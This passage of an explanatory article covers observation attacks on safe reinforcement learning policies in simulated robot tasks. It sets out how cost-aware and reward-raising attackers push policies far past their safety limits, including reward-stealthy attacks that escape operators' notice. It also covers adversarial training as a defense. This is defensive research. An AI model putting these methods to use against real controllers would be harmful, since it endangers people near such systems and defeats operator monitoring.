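# Adversarial training of constrained reinforcement learning policies against attackers that raise safety cost through false observations

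## What is a constrained policy, and how can false observations make it unsafe?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each time step the program, usually called the agent, receives a description of its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In current work the policy is nearly always a neural network, which training adjusts to maximize the total reward. Constrained reinforcement learning, often called safe reinforcement learning, adds a second number, the cost, which counts safety violations such as a car exceeding a speed limit or a drone leaving its permitted area. A constrained policy must maximize total reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below a fixed limit.

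A constrained policy can stay within its safety cost limit in simulation but exceed it by a wide margin when its observations are slightly wrong. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) were the first to study this problem systematically, in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. They also proposed adversarial training as a defense, which exposes the policy to false observations while it learns.

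### The constrained decision process

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, which the literature generally credits to Eitan Altman's work of the 1990s. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, and a rule p(s′|s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. Each step yields a reward r and a nonnegative cost c. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less. At γ = 0.995, the value Liu and colleagues used, a reward 100 steps away has about 61% of the weight of an immediate one.

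For a policy π, write R(π) for the expected total reward and C(π) for the expected total cost:

R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] and C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ]

The sums run over the time steps t, and the expectation E averages over everything random in the environment and in the policy. The problem is then to find the policy that

maximizes R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ κ,

where κ is the cost limit. Experiments often drop the discount from the cost and simply count violations over an episode of fixed length. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, did so, and it makes the numbers easier to read.

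The limit applies to the average over many episodes. With κ = 5, a policy that has no violations in half of its episodes and ten in each of the others satisfies the constraint. "Safe" in this literature is therefore weaker than the everyday sense.

Keeping the cost separate, with its own limit, lets an engineer state and check the requirement directly. The alternative is to subtract the cost from the reward and train on the result. Liu and colleagues object that someone must then choose by hand how heavily to weight cost against reward, which takes good knowledge of the task, and that the combined score is hard to interpret.

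### How a constrained policy learns

Most of the experiments on false observations start from PPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that combines a general method for improving a policy with an automatic penalty on cost.

To improve, the policy needs to estimate the consequences of its actions, which it does using learned functions called critics. The reward critic Q_r(s, a) predicts the total future reward after taking action a in state s, and the cost critic Q_c(s, a) does the same for future cost. A critic is trained to make its successive predictions consistent. If the agent takes action a in state s, incurs cost c and arrives in s′, then Q_c(s, a) should equal c plus γ times the critic's prediction for s′. The training step reduces the squared difference between the two.

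PPO, short for Proximal Policy Optimization, is the part that changes the policy. It runs the current policy to collect a batch of experience and estimates for each action the advantage A, meaning how much better the action turned out than the policy's average behavior in that state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A large change based on one batch can ruin a policy, so PPO limits the change. If w is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, the algorithm maximizes

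min(w·A, clip(w, 1 − δ, 1 + δ)·A),

where "clip" cuts w off at the two ends of the interval. Once w has left the interval in the profitable direction, moving it further gains nothing. (PPO by itself needs only predictions for states, not for state-action pairs. Liu and colleagues trained Q_r and Q_c in addition because their attackers use them.)

The Lagrange multiplier λ brings in the cost limit. It is a penalty rate, never negative, and the policy now maximizes

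R(π) − λ·(C(π) − κ).

After each round of training the algorithm measures the cost and adjusts the rate:

λ ← max(0, λ + K·(C(π) − κ)),

with K a small step size. While the cost is above the limit, λ grows and violations become more expensive. When the cost falls below the limit, λ shrinks and the policy can go back to pursuing reward. Nobody has to pick the exchange rate in advance.

This update has a known defect, which Stooke and colleagues analyzed with the tools of control engineering. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, so it lags behind the cost. By the time the cost has come down to the limit, λ stands at its peak and goes on pushing, and the policy becomes too cautious. Then λ drains away, the cost climbs back through the limit, and the cycle repeats. Control engineers call a rule that responds only to the accumulated error "integral control", and they know this oscillation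 well. Their standard remedy is to add a proportional term, which responds to the present error, and a derivative term, which responds to its trend. The result is a PID controller:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·D)

Δ is the current excess of cost over the limit. I is the running sum of Δ, kept at or above zero. D is the rise in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell, so this term resists only increases. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the older rule. On a task where a simulated four-legged robot has to press buttons among hazards, Stooke and colleagues found that the proportional term damped the oscillations at all four cost limits they plotted, from 50 to 200.

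They made two further choices that later work kept. They divided the whole objective by 1 + λ, because a large multiplier would otherwise produce destructively large updates, and they used separate networks to predict reward and cost. A single network trained on the combined signal would become outdated whenever λ changed, and PID control can change λ quickly.

### False observations

The policy described so far receives the true state, but real systems work from sensor readings or from the output of a perception system that processes them. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) attributes the mismatch between the observed and actual state to sensor errors, limited sensor capacity, and attackers who deliberately tamper with the input. Many robust training methods treat all of these errors as adversarial, because a policy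 that withstands deliberately harmful errors should also withstand accidental ones of the same size.

The observation attacker is a function ν that replaces the true state s with a false observation ν(s). It may not change the state by more than a fixed amount, the perturbation radius ε:

‖ν(s) − s‖ ≤ ε

The permitted observations form a region around s called the ε-ball. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues measure distance as the largest change in any single coordinate (the ℓ∞ norm), so the ball is shaped like a box and an attacker can shift every number in the observation at once, each by up to ε. The notation π∘ν stands for the attacked policy, which applies π to the observation that ν returns.

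In an attacked time step, the environment is in state s, but the attacker gives the policy the observation ν(s). The policy draws an action a from π(·|ν(s)). The environment then moves from the true state s to s′ according to p(s′|s, a), and the cost depends on the true states and the action. The attacker can change only what the policy observes. It cannot move the robot, alter the physics or tamper with the count of violations.

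Suppose a car is traveling just under its speed limit and the attacker slightly lowers the speed in its observation. The policy responds correctly to the false reading by accelerating, which takes the car over the limit. The environment records a violation because the actual speed is too high. Every unit of cost under attack is therefore a real violation, and the attacker can cause one only through the policy's response to the false input. An engineer wants C(π∘ν) ≤ κ for every attacker within the ball, but ordinary constrained training aims only at C(π) ≤ κ.

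*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same decision process and ε-ball, but studies perturbations that are linked from one step to the next and can grow over time. It describes conventional constrained policies as markedly vulnerable to attack.

### Why there is little margin for error

When violating the constraint can earn more reward, a policy that stays below the cost limit gives up reward it could have earned. Suppose the limit is 5, one policy has an expected cost of 3, and a reckless policy earns more reward at an expected cost of 43. Choosing the reckless policy at random in 5% of episodes raises the average reward and brings the average cost to exactly 5, so the first policy is not optimal. Liu and colleagues prove that in all such tasks, if policies may make this kind of random choice at the start of an episode, the optimal policy's expected cost equals the limit.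 They call policies that earn more than the best safe policy "tempting" and show that every tempting policy violates the constraint.

Trained policies are not optimal, and they follow this rule only roughly. Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, trained four simulated robots with a Lagrangian method closely related to PPO-Lagrangian. The final costs were 89% to 97% of the limit on a task of moving around a circle, and 52% to 160% on a running task.

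### The Run and Circle tasks

Most of the evidence on false observations comes from those two tasks, which are part of Bullet-Safety-Gym, an open-source collection of simulated environments that Gronauer built at the Technical University of Munich. Liu and colleagues used three of its robots. Car has four wheels, and its policy sets a target wheel speed and a steering angle. Drone is a quadrotor whose policy sets the speed of each rotor. Ant walks on four legs with eight motorized joints. The robots differ a good deal in difficulty. Seven numbers describe Car's body, 17 describe Drone's and 33 describe Ant's.

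In Run, the robot moves down an avenue between two boundaries toward a distant imaginary target. Its reward at each step is the distance by which it has come closer to the target, plus a small term specific to the robot. Its cost is

1 if |y| > y_lim, plus 1 if speed > v_lim,

where y is the sideways position. A robot that is both out of bounds and too fast thus incurs a cost of 2 in one step. The boundaries are not solid, so nothing physically stops the robot from crossing them. The temptation is plain, since going faster earns more. Gronauer measured how strong it is by training a policy that ignored cost altogether. With Car it ended at 19.4 times the cost limit, and the Lagrangian policy that stayed within the limit earned only 23% as much reward.

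In Circle, the robot earns reward for moving quickly around a circle of radius ρ while staying close to its circumference:

reward = (x·v_y − y·v_x) / (1 + |√(x² + y²) − ρ|), plus the robot's own term

The numerator grows with the speed of travel around the center, and the denominator grows with distance from the circumference. Each step with |x| > x_lim has a cost of 1. Since x_lim is smaller than ρ, the left and right edges of the circle lie outside the safe zone. A policy that follows the whole circle breaks the constraint twice per lap, so a safe policy has to cut off both sides.

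Liu and colleagues set the cost limit at 5 per episode in all six combinations of task and robot. They allowed the attacker a larger radius with Car, because its tasks are simpler and easier to train. The last column of the table gives the average cost of PPO-Lagrangian policies that had no defense and faced no attack.

| Task | Steps per episode | Radius ε | Cost without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
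| Car-Run | 200 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Drone-Run | 100 | 0.025 | 0.00 |
| Ant-Run | 200 | 0.025 | 1.30 |
| Car-Circle | 300 | 0.05 | 1.32 |
| Drone-Circle | 300 | 0.025 | 4.55 |
| Ant-Circle | 300 | 0.025 | 4.47 |

Gronauer sets a default cost limit of 25 for these tasks, with episodes of 500 steps for Car and Drone and 1,000 for Ant, so raw costs from the two works are not comparable.

Only Drone-Circle and Ant-Circle come close to the cost limit of 5. The Run policies have costs well below it, but these make the policies look safer than they are, because the cost is all or nothing. A car just below the speed limit has zero cost, the same as a parked car, and the reward pushes the car toward the speed limit. A low cost without attack is therefore a poor measure of how far the robot is from its next violation.

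In the Car-Run task, the undefended car has an average cost of 0.16 per episode when its observations are true. When an attacker who seeks out high-cost actions can shift each observed number by up to 0.05, the average rises to about 184 in an episode of 200 steps, nearly 37 times the limit. The standard deviation was below 1 across 50 test episodes for each of five separately trained policies, so a few unlucky runs do not explain the increase. The reward also rose, from 561 to 625. Since reward in Run is mostly progress toward the target, the car must have been driving faster. It probably broke the speed limit on almost every step once it had accelerated, though the published totals do not separate speeding from boundary crossings.

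The failure is easier to see in Circle. Videos on the project page of Liu and colleagues show an undefended car that stays between two yellow planes, which mark the safe zone, when its observations are true or only randomly disturbed. Under attacks aimed at cost or reward, the same car drives out through the planes.

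## How does an attacker aim at safety cost instead of reward?

Early attacks on reinforcement learning policies aimed only to lower the reward. Liu and colleagues found that this often fails to make a constrained policy violate its safety limits. For example, a car that slows to a crawl because of confusing observations gets little reward but stays under the speed limit. To cause violations reliably, the attacker needs an objective based on cost or, less obviously, one that raises the reward.

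### A vehicle on a line

Suppose that a vehicle's state is a single number, its position y. The vehicle earns more the higher y is, but it must stay at or below 1, and every step above 1 has a cost of 1. Its policy steers toward a target position g using the observed position ỹ, so the vehicle moves by

y′ = y − k(ỹ − g),

where k is the strength of the correction. Let g = 0.8 and k = 1. When the observation is true, ỹ equals y and the new position is 0.8. The vehicle reaches its target in one step and stays there, 0.2 below the boundary.

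Now an attacker with a perturbation radius of 0.25 shows the policy ỹ = y − 0.25. The vehicle seems to be lower than it is, so the policy moves it up:

y′ = y − (y − 0.25 − 0.8) = 1.05

At the next step the true position is 1.05 and the observation is 0.80, which is the target, so the policy leaves the vehicle where it is. From then on every step is a violation, and the vehicle earns more reward than it did without the attack. A weaker correction would only delay the violations. With k = 0.5 and a start at 0.8, the vehicle crosses the boundary on the third step and approaches the same resting point of 1.05.

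If the attacker shifts the observation the other way, to y + 0.25, the vehicle settles at 0.55, where it loses reward but commits no violations.

### The attackers and their objectives

The attackers differ in which false observation s̃ they pick from the ε-ball around the true state s. In the table, a is an action the policy samples given s̃, and E is the average over those actions. The last column applies each rule to the vehicle.

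| Attacker | Choice of s̃ within the ε-ball | Vehicle's next position |
|---|---|---|
| Random | a uniform random draw | anywhere from 0.55 to 1.05 |
| Maximum action difference (MAD) | the largest change in the policy's action distribution | 0.55 or 1.05 |
| Adaptive MAD | as MAD, but only in states with high predicted cost | 0.55 or 1.05 if attacked, otherwise 0.80 |
| Minimum-reward | the lowest E[Q_r(s, a)] | 0.55 |
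| Maximum-cost (MC) | the highest E[Q_c(s, a)] | 1.05 |
| Maximum-reward (MR) | the highest E[Q_r(s, a)] | 1.05 |
| Mixed | the highest w·E[Q_c(s, a)] + (1 − w)·E[Q_r(s, a)] | 1.05 |

The random attacker is the usual baseline. Against the vehicle, it causes a violation only when it lowers the observation by more than 0.2, which happens in 10% of steps. With the same radius, the MC attacker causes a violation in every step.

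Huan Zhang and colleagues designed the MAD attacker in 2020 for ordinary reinforcement learning, where it lowers reward well. It measures the change in the policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Liu and colleagues use policies that draw actions from a normal distribution whose spread σ does not depend on the observation. For such a policy on the vehicle, the divergence is

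k²(ỹ − y)² / 2σ².

The MAD objective squares the difference, so it gives the same score whether the observation is shifted up or down by 0.25, even though one direction is safe and the other is unsafe.

Liu and colleagues tried to fix this with Adaptive MAD. A large change of action does little harm far from the safety boundary, so Adaptive MAD alters the observation only when the state's predicted future cost exceeds a threshold. In practice, they ranked states by predicted cost and attacked the top 10%. This improves the timing of the attack, but it still changes the action in an arbitrary direction.

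On the vehicle, the maximum-cost (MC) and maximum-reward (MR) attackers choose the same direction, because moving up raises both reward and cost. The mixed attacker therefore chooses that direction too, for any weight w between 0 and 1. The minimum-reward attacker pushes the vehicle the opposite way, to safety.

### Searching for the false observation

For a robot with dozens of sensor values, nobody can try every observation in the ball. Liu and colleagues use the fact that the policy and the critics are differentiable networks. The attacker starts from the true state and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the critic's prediction:

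s̃ ← Proj[s̃ + η·∇Q(s, π(s̃))]

The gradient ∇ is taken with respect to s̃, and η is the step size. Q is the cost critic for MC and the reward critic for MR. The gradient passes backward through the critic, which gives the change in predicted cost or reward when the action changes, and then through the policy, which gives the change in action when the observation changes. If the step leaves the ε-ball, Proj moves s̃ back to the nearest point in it. The ball is a box in these experiments, so Proj clips each number in s̃ to within ε of its true value.

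For the vehicle, a higher action raises the reward and a higher observation lowers the action, so the gradient of predicted reward with respect to ỹ is negative. The MR search therefore lowers ỹ until the projection stops it at y − 0.25.

The critic always receives the true state s because the next state follows from s. Liu and colleagues add that a critic may predict badly in states it has not seen. They allowed up to 200 steps per search but report that the search usually converges after a few, in under 10 milliseconds.

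Choosing false observations against a fixed policy is itself a decision process, in which the attacker's action is the observation it shows the policy. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that optimal maximum-cost (MC) and maximum-reward (MR) attackers exist, and that neither would gain by choosing observations at random. Finding either attacker exactly would require planning over the whole episode. The practical attackers instead optimize one step at a time, using critics that predict the policy's future cost or reward without an attack. They therefore choose each false observation as if the attack ended right afterwards.

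Because the cost is all or nothing, the cost critic may be flat well inside the safe region, which leaves the MC search with no gradient to follow. The reward critic rarely has this problem, because faster progress earns more reward almost everywhere.

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, encountered a flat cost critic when they attacked an undefended policy that drove a small wheeled robot around an indoor track. The MC attack, which followed the cost critic, mainly reduced the throttle, and the robot left the track in 3 of 10 runs. A variant of MAD with access to the policy's gradients drove it off the track in all 5 runs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MC because the training constraint covered only speed, while the score also counted fast turning and every step lost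 after the robot had left the track. MC also had to use a critic that rates states instead of state-action pairs.

### Why raising the reward makes a policy unsafe

Liu and colleagues use a short proof by contradiction to justify the MR attacker, which looks like a strange choice because it has the same objective as ordinary training.

1. Let π* be the best safe policy. Its expected cost is within the limit κ, and no other policy within the limit earns more.
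2. Suppose an attacker ν raises its reward, so that R(π*∘ν) > R(π*).
3. The attacked policy π*∘ν is itself a rule that assigns actions to true states: in state s, do what π* would do on seeing ν(s). It can therefore be compared with every other policy.
4. If its expected cost were within κ, it would be a safe policy that earns more than the best safe policy. No such policy exists, so C(π*∘ν) > κ.

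An attacker can raise safety cost without any information about the constraint by choosing false observations that lead the policy to collect more reward. This works in tasks where violating the constraint earns more reward. In such a task, the best safe policy already collects as much reward as the constraint allows, so it can only collect more by violating the constraint.

The MC attacker has a parallel justification. Since the optimal policy's expected cost already equals the limit, any increase is a violation.

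The MR argument holds only if the attack raises the reward and the policy is optimal. Raising the reward requires a large enough radius and a successful search, and trained policies are only close to optimal. For example, the vehicle with its target at 0.8 could still earn more reward safely. An attacker with a radius of 0.15 would move it to 0.95, where it violates nothing. If the target were 1, the best position allowed, any radius above zero would be enough to cause a violation. The proof also shows only that the cost exceeds the limit, and the excess could be tiny.

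### Effectiveness and reward stealthiness

Liu and colleagues judge an attack by two differences:

effectiveness = C(π∘ν) − C(π)

reward stealthiness = R(π∘ν) − R(π)

They call an attack effective if the first is above zero and stealthy if the second is zero or more. An effective attack need not break the constraint. If the limit is 5, an attack that raises the expected cost from 0 to 3 is effective, but the policy still satisfies the constraint.

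The second measure assumes that operators can usually track task performance, such as speed or distance to the goal, while a safety signal may not register anything until a collision. They would therefore notice a sharp fall in reward, but would have no warning if reward stayed steady. Liu and colleagues considered treating unusually high reward as suspicious too, but decided against it because operators normally set a minimum for performance and it is hard to say how early an arrival is too early.

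The cutoff at zero is rather strict. In the MetaDrive driving simulator, an attack by Fan and colleagues raised the average cost of an undefended policy from 0.01 to 11.93, while the reward fell from 256.5 to 246.7. This attack is not stealthy by the definition, although few operators would notice a 4% drop in reward.

### Results on undefended PPO-Lagrangian policies

Liu and colleagues then ran the attackers against trained PPO-Lagrangian policies that had no defense, using the same perturbation radius for every attacker in a given task. The table shows the average cost per episode, again over 50 episodes for each of five trained policies, with a cost limit of 5. The last column shows the change in reward under the MR attacker.

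| Task | Random | MAD | Adaptive MAD | MC | MR | Reward change, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 16.7 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 | +11% |
| Drone-Run | 20.5 | 48.3 | 1.8 | 79.0 | 78.8 | +4% |
| Ant-Run | 2.2 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 65.6 | 120.7 | +2% |
| Car-Circle | 29.6 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 | −34% |
| Drone-Circle | 14.3 | 42.0 | 29.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 | −83% |
| Ant-Circle | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 67.4 | 80.6 | +24% |

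MC and MR raised the cost to between 4 and 37 times the limit across all six tasks, and in five of them they raised it more than any other attacker did. MR was as strong as MC in Car-Run and Drone-Run and clearly stronger in Ant-Run and Car-Circle.

In that last result, MR caused almost twice as much cost as MC in Ant-Run and more than twice as much in Car-Circle. By definition, no attacker can cause more cost than an exact MC attacker, so the practical MC search must miss the worst observations by a wide margin. Its one-step horizon and the flat stretches of the cost critic are both plausible reasons, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

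MR raised the reward in four tasks, so it was both effective and stealthy there. In Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, it greatly reduced the reward it was trying to increase. The proof does not cover those two cases because its second step fails, so the violations there must have had another cause. A greedy search can easily go wrong in Circle tasks, where a burst of speed earns reward immediately but may carry the robot off the circumference for the rest of the lap. MC kept the reward within 2% of its normal level in Drone-Run, Ant-Run and Ant-Circle.

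MAD's results varied widely between tasks. In Car-Run it reduced the reward by 11% and caused almost no violations, fewer than random noise did. In Car-Circle it cut the reward by more than half, but the average cost stayed just below the limit. Liu and colleagues explain that a policy that performs badly tends to stay away from the risky regions where the reward is. This explanation does not fit the drones, for which MAD produced costs of 48 and 42. The reward in Drone-Run did not fall either (351, against 346 without attack), so the false observations probably made the drone fly too fast rather than too slowly. MAD does not select the direction in which it changes the policy's actions, so it sometimes makes them more dangerous.

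Adaptive MAD caused more safety cost than MAD in the two Car tasks, marginally more in Ant-Circle, and less in the other three tasks. Liu and colleagues call Adaptive MAD the stronger attacker, but their averages support this in only half of the tasks.

MAD beat MC and MR only in Drone-Circle, and that ranking is weak because the standard deviations were about 30 around averages of 20 to 42. The total costs may also understate the damage, since an episode that ends early leaves less time for violations. Fan and colleagues observed this effect in Drone-Circle when they tried their own attack on one of the policies that Liu and colleagues had released. As they raised the radius from 0.01 to 0.20, the cost per step rose from 0.09 to 0.26, but the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%, and the total cost fell at the larger radii. MC and MR both reduced the reward by about 80%,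 which would fit with drones crashing early.

The minimum-reward attacker confirms the point of the vehicle example. Liu and colleagues tested it in four tasks:

| Task | Reward lost | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 12% | 0.00 |
| Drone-Run | 24% | 0.00 |
| Ant-Run | 27% | 0.03 |
| Ant-Circle | 57% | 1.17 |

The cost did not rise above its level without attack in any of them, and it fell in three. An engineer who tested these policies only against reward-lowering attacks would have concluded that they were safe.

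Liu and colleagues tried weighting the mixed attacker's MC and MR objectives 3:1, 1:1 and 1:3. In Car-Run the cost was 184 at all three weights. In Car-Circle it was 85, 78 and 75, but the standard deviations were 36 to 41, so the differences mean little. They found no weight that was best overall, and they suspect that the best weight depends on which of the two critics is more accurate.

Xu and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with ten training runs per task and a simulated ball as well as the car. Under MC, the average cost of their undefended policies was 282 in Car-Run, 76 in Ball-Circle and 26 in Car-Circle. MAD barely changed the car's cost, as before (0.2 in Car-Run and 0.4 in Car-Circle). In Ball-Run, however, the cost was higher under MAD (49) than under MC (11). The MAD figure has a standard deviation of 161, which suggests that a few very high-cost episodes account for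 most of the average.

### Other training algorithms

To check whether the failure was peculiar to PPO-Lagrangian, Liu and colleagues attacked policies from three other constrained algorithms in the two Car tasks. FOCOPS, like PPO, learns only from fresh experience, while SAC-Lagrangian and CVPO reuse old experience. SAC-Lagrangian also gives the policy a bonus, with weight α, for keeping its actions random. The table gives the average cost per episode, again for undefended policies.

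| Algorithm | Task | No attack | MC | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | Car-Circle | 0.0 | 31.3 | 48.9 |
| FOCOPS | Car-Run | 0.0 | 27.0 | 25.1 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, α = 0.1 | Car-Circle | 1.0 | 112.5 | 43.5 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, α = 0.1 | Car-Run | 0.3 | 167.8 | 158.7 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, α = 0.0001 | Car-Circle | 5.2 | 84.2 | 53.0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, α = 0.0001 | Car-Run | 0.0 | 41.9 | 15.2 |
| CVPO | Car-Circle | 0.0 | 98.0 | 51.5 |
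| CVPO | Car-Run | 0.0 | 23.2 | 14.4 |

All of them exceed the cost limit of 5 under both attackers. Random behavior does not protect them either. The largest of the four α values that Liu and colleagues tried gave the highest cost under MC in both tasks.

MC was stronger than MR against every SAC-Lagrangian and CVPO policy, whereas MR was usually stronger against PPO-Lagrangian policies. SAC-Lagrangian and CVPO need state-action critics for their own training, which PPO-Lagrangian does not. Better cost critics may explain the difference, though nobody has tested this.

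The FOCOPS and CVPO cars had much lower costs in Car-Run than the PPO-Lagrangian car, whose cost was 184. They also earned less reward without attack (509 and 530, against 561), so they probably drove further below the speed limit. Fan and colleagues' own FOCOPS policies likewise drove more slowly than the PPO-Lagrangian car. Those policies had no violations at radii up to 0.10 and costs of 29 to 68 at a radius of 0.20, where the PPO-Lagrangian car's cost reached 257. Driving further below the limit corresponds to lowering the target g in the vehicle example.

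### Attacks without access to the critics

MC and MR need the policy's gradients and its critics. That is no obstacle for a developer who attacks a policy in order to test or train it, but an outsider would seldom have either. Fan and colleagues therefore built an attack from recordings alone. They took 20 episodes of safe driving or flying and trained three models of their own:

- a score that separates the states in the recordings from those that a learning policy visits
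- a substitute for the target policy
- a model that predicts the next observation from the current one and an action

The attacker then searches for a perturbation that leads the substitute policy to a next observation with a high score, and shows the perturbed observation to the real policy. It never queries the real policy during the search, but it needs a copy of the task environment to train its models.

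They tested this attack on undefended policies in four Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks and in MetaDrive, at three radii each. It caused more cost than random perturbations in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and radius, and in 7 of those it also beat both MC and MR. It failed at the smallest radius in Car-Run, where it raised the cost only to 1.9, less than random perturbations did. The recordings need not come from the policy under attack. When they came from a different safe policy for the same task, the median cost was 1.03 times as high as with the target's own recordings.

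## How does training against a cost-aware attacker work?

Liu and colleagues also turned their attackers into a defense. Their method attacks the policy in every training episode, so that violations raise the penalty while the policy can still change. They call the resulting policies ADV-PPOL(MC) and ADV-PPOL(MR), depending on whether the maximum-cost or the maximum-reward attacker supplied the false observations. (PPOL is short for PPO-Lagrangian.)

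### The objective

An ordinary constrained policy maximizes R(π) while keeping C(π) at or below κ. A robust policy should do the same when an attacker ν supplies its observations:

maximize R(π∘ν) subject to C(π∘ν) ≤ κ, for every attacker ν within the ε-ball.

Nobody can run episodes against every possible attacker, so ADV-PPOL trains against one, either MC or MR. The Lagrange multiplier λ then turns the constrained problem into a min-max problem:

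min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [R(π∘ν) − λ·(C(π∘ν) − κ)]

The inner maximization chooses the policy for a given λ. The outer minimization raises λ when the attacked policy's cost exceeds the limit, because a larger λ then makes the bracketed expression smaller, and lowers λ otherwise. This is ordinary PPO-Lagrangian with π∘ν in place of π. The attacker's search for harmful observations is a separate step, not shown in the formula, that the algorithm repeats as the policy changes.

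The MR attacker is an unusual choice for adversarial training because it pushes reward up, just as the policy does, and only λ restrains them. Liu and colleagues argue that maximizing reward always pulls a constrained policy toward tempting behavior, and that the MR attacker exaggerates this pull, so a policy that stays within the limit under this attack must have learned to stay well away from such behavior.

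### One round of training

The algorithm starts with an untrained policy, untrained critics and a small perturbation radius. Each round then has five steps.

1. **Run attacked episodes.** At every time step the attacker searches the current ε-ball around the true state s for a false observation s̃, and the policy acts on it.
2. **Update the multiplier and the policy.** The PID controller sets λ from the cost of the attacked episodes. PPO then makes 80 passes of small updates to the policy (160 in Ant-Circle), using the true reward and the true cost.
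3. **Update both critics.** The cost critic Q_c(s, a) moves toward c + γ·Q′_c(s′, a′), where a′ is an action the current policy would take next. The reward critic does the same with r in place of c.
4. **Update the slow-moving copies.** Q′_r and Q′_c are copies of the critics. Their parameters φ′ follow the critics' parameters φ by φ′ ← ρφ′ + (1 − ρ)φ. The closer ρ is to 1, the more slowly they move.
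5. **Rebuild the attacker.** The next round's attacker searches with the new policy and the new critics, in a slightly larger ball. The radius grows linearly until it reaches ε.

The attack has to happen during the episode. If a developer collected ordinary episodes and altered the observations afterwards, the policy would receive false inputs, but the recorded car would still have moved as it does on true ones. It would never have sped up, so the record would contain no speeding violations to learn from. When the attack happens live, the policy's response to a false reading moves the car, the environment counts the violation, and λ changes in response.

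The policy update uses the false observation s̃ as its input, because the action came from π(·|s̃). PPO compares an action's new probability with its old one, and the comparison is meaningful only if both are computed from the observation the policy received. The update is otherwise ordinary PPO-Lagrangian. Smoothing defenses penalize the policy for responding differently to true and false observations, but Liu and colleagues add no such penalty.

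Only the attacker uses the critics in step 3. They can learn from stored experience because the attacker doesn't change the environment, so taking action a in true state s has the same consequences whatever the policy observed. The slow copies keep this learning stable. A critic's training target includes a critic's prediction, so errors could compound if the target changed in step with the critic being trained.

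The attacker is a search through the policy and a critic, so it changes whenever they do. This matters because a policy may learn to resist one set of false observations and remain vulnerable to others. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), which trains a shared policy for many agents to find routes without colliding, uses less computation by computing attacks against a frozen, pre-trained baseline and inserting them into only a fraction of each training batch. This keeps the attacker stable during training, but it exploits the baseline's weaknesses, which the policy being trained may no longer share.

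### Why the radius starts small

Liu and colleagues expect a strong attacker at the start of training to keep the policy from exploring and make it too conservative. In the Run tasks, for example, a full-strength attacker could turn an untrained policy's every attempt at speed into violations. λ would then climb, and the quickest way to lower the cost would be to stop moving, since a parked car has zero cost. A policy that hardly moves gathers no experience of driving fast within the limit, so it may never learn to do so.

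If the attacker's radius grows during training, the policy can learn the task first and become more cautious gradually. In the example of the vehicle on a line, an MC attacker of radius ε moves the vehicle's resting point from the target g to g + ε, so with the boundary at 1, the best safe target is 1 − ε. As the radius grows from 0 to 0.25, this target falls from 1 to 0.75, and each round of training only has to move it a little.

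Liu and colleagues do not compare the schedule with a constant radius, so its benefit is unmeasured. Some support for the schedule comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot whose state has 111 numbers. When every observation during data collection was adversarial, one of their two methods became too pessimistic and training broke down. An equal mix of true and attacked observations generally worked well. They could perturb every observation on HalfCheetah, a simpler two-legged robot, which suggests the risk of breakdown is greater in harder tasks.

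### What the contraction result guarantees

A policy can improve only if the algorithm can tell how good it is. Liu and colleagues prove that an attack does not get in the way of this, as long as the attacker stays fixed. Let V(s) be a guess at the total future reward or cost from state s under attack, and let f be the reward or cost of a single step. One update of the guess is

(TV)(s) = Σₐ π(a|ν(s)) · Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) · [f(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

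This is the standard update (the Bellman operator) with π(a|ν(s)) in place of π(a|s). The proof that it converges is short:

1. Take two different guesses, U and V, and apply the update to both.
2. The single-step terms f are the same in both results, so they cancel.
3. What remains is γ times an average of U(s′) − V(s′) over the possible next states.
4. An average cannot exceed the largest of its terms. The largest gap between the two guesses therefore shrinks at least by the factor γ.

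An update with this property is called a contraction. Repeating it makes every starting guess converge to the same value, the true reward or cost of the attacked policy. At γ = 0.995, the gap halves after about 138 updates and falls below 1% of its original size after 919.

As in the MR proof, the reason is that π is another policy under a fixed attacker, so evaluating it is an ordinary constrained problem.

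This guarantee is surely necessary for adversarial training to succeed, and Liu and colleagues call it crucial, but it explains little of that success because it holds for any fixed attacker, including a useless one. It also covers only evaluation. Liu and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the policy and λ settle at a local optimum if the learning rates are suitable and the noise is bounded, but ADV-PPOL replaces the attacker after every round, so the problem keeps changing. The evidence that the whole procedure works comes from experiments, which use neural networks, whereas the proof assumes a separate stored value for each state.

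### Costs under the attacker used in training

Liu and colleagues trained and tested ADV-PPOL on the same six tasks as the undefended policies, using the same radius for training and testing. The table compares its average cost per episode, when the training and test attackers are of the same kind, with the costs of undefended policies and policies trained on random noise. The cost limit is 5.

| Task | MC attack: undefended | MC attack: noise-trained | MC attack: MC-trained | MR attack: undefended | MR attack: noise-trained | MR attack: MR-trained |
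|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 184.0 | 183.8 | 0.0 | 184.1 | 183.9 | 0.04 |
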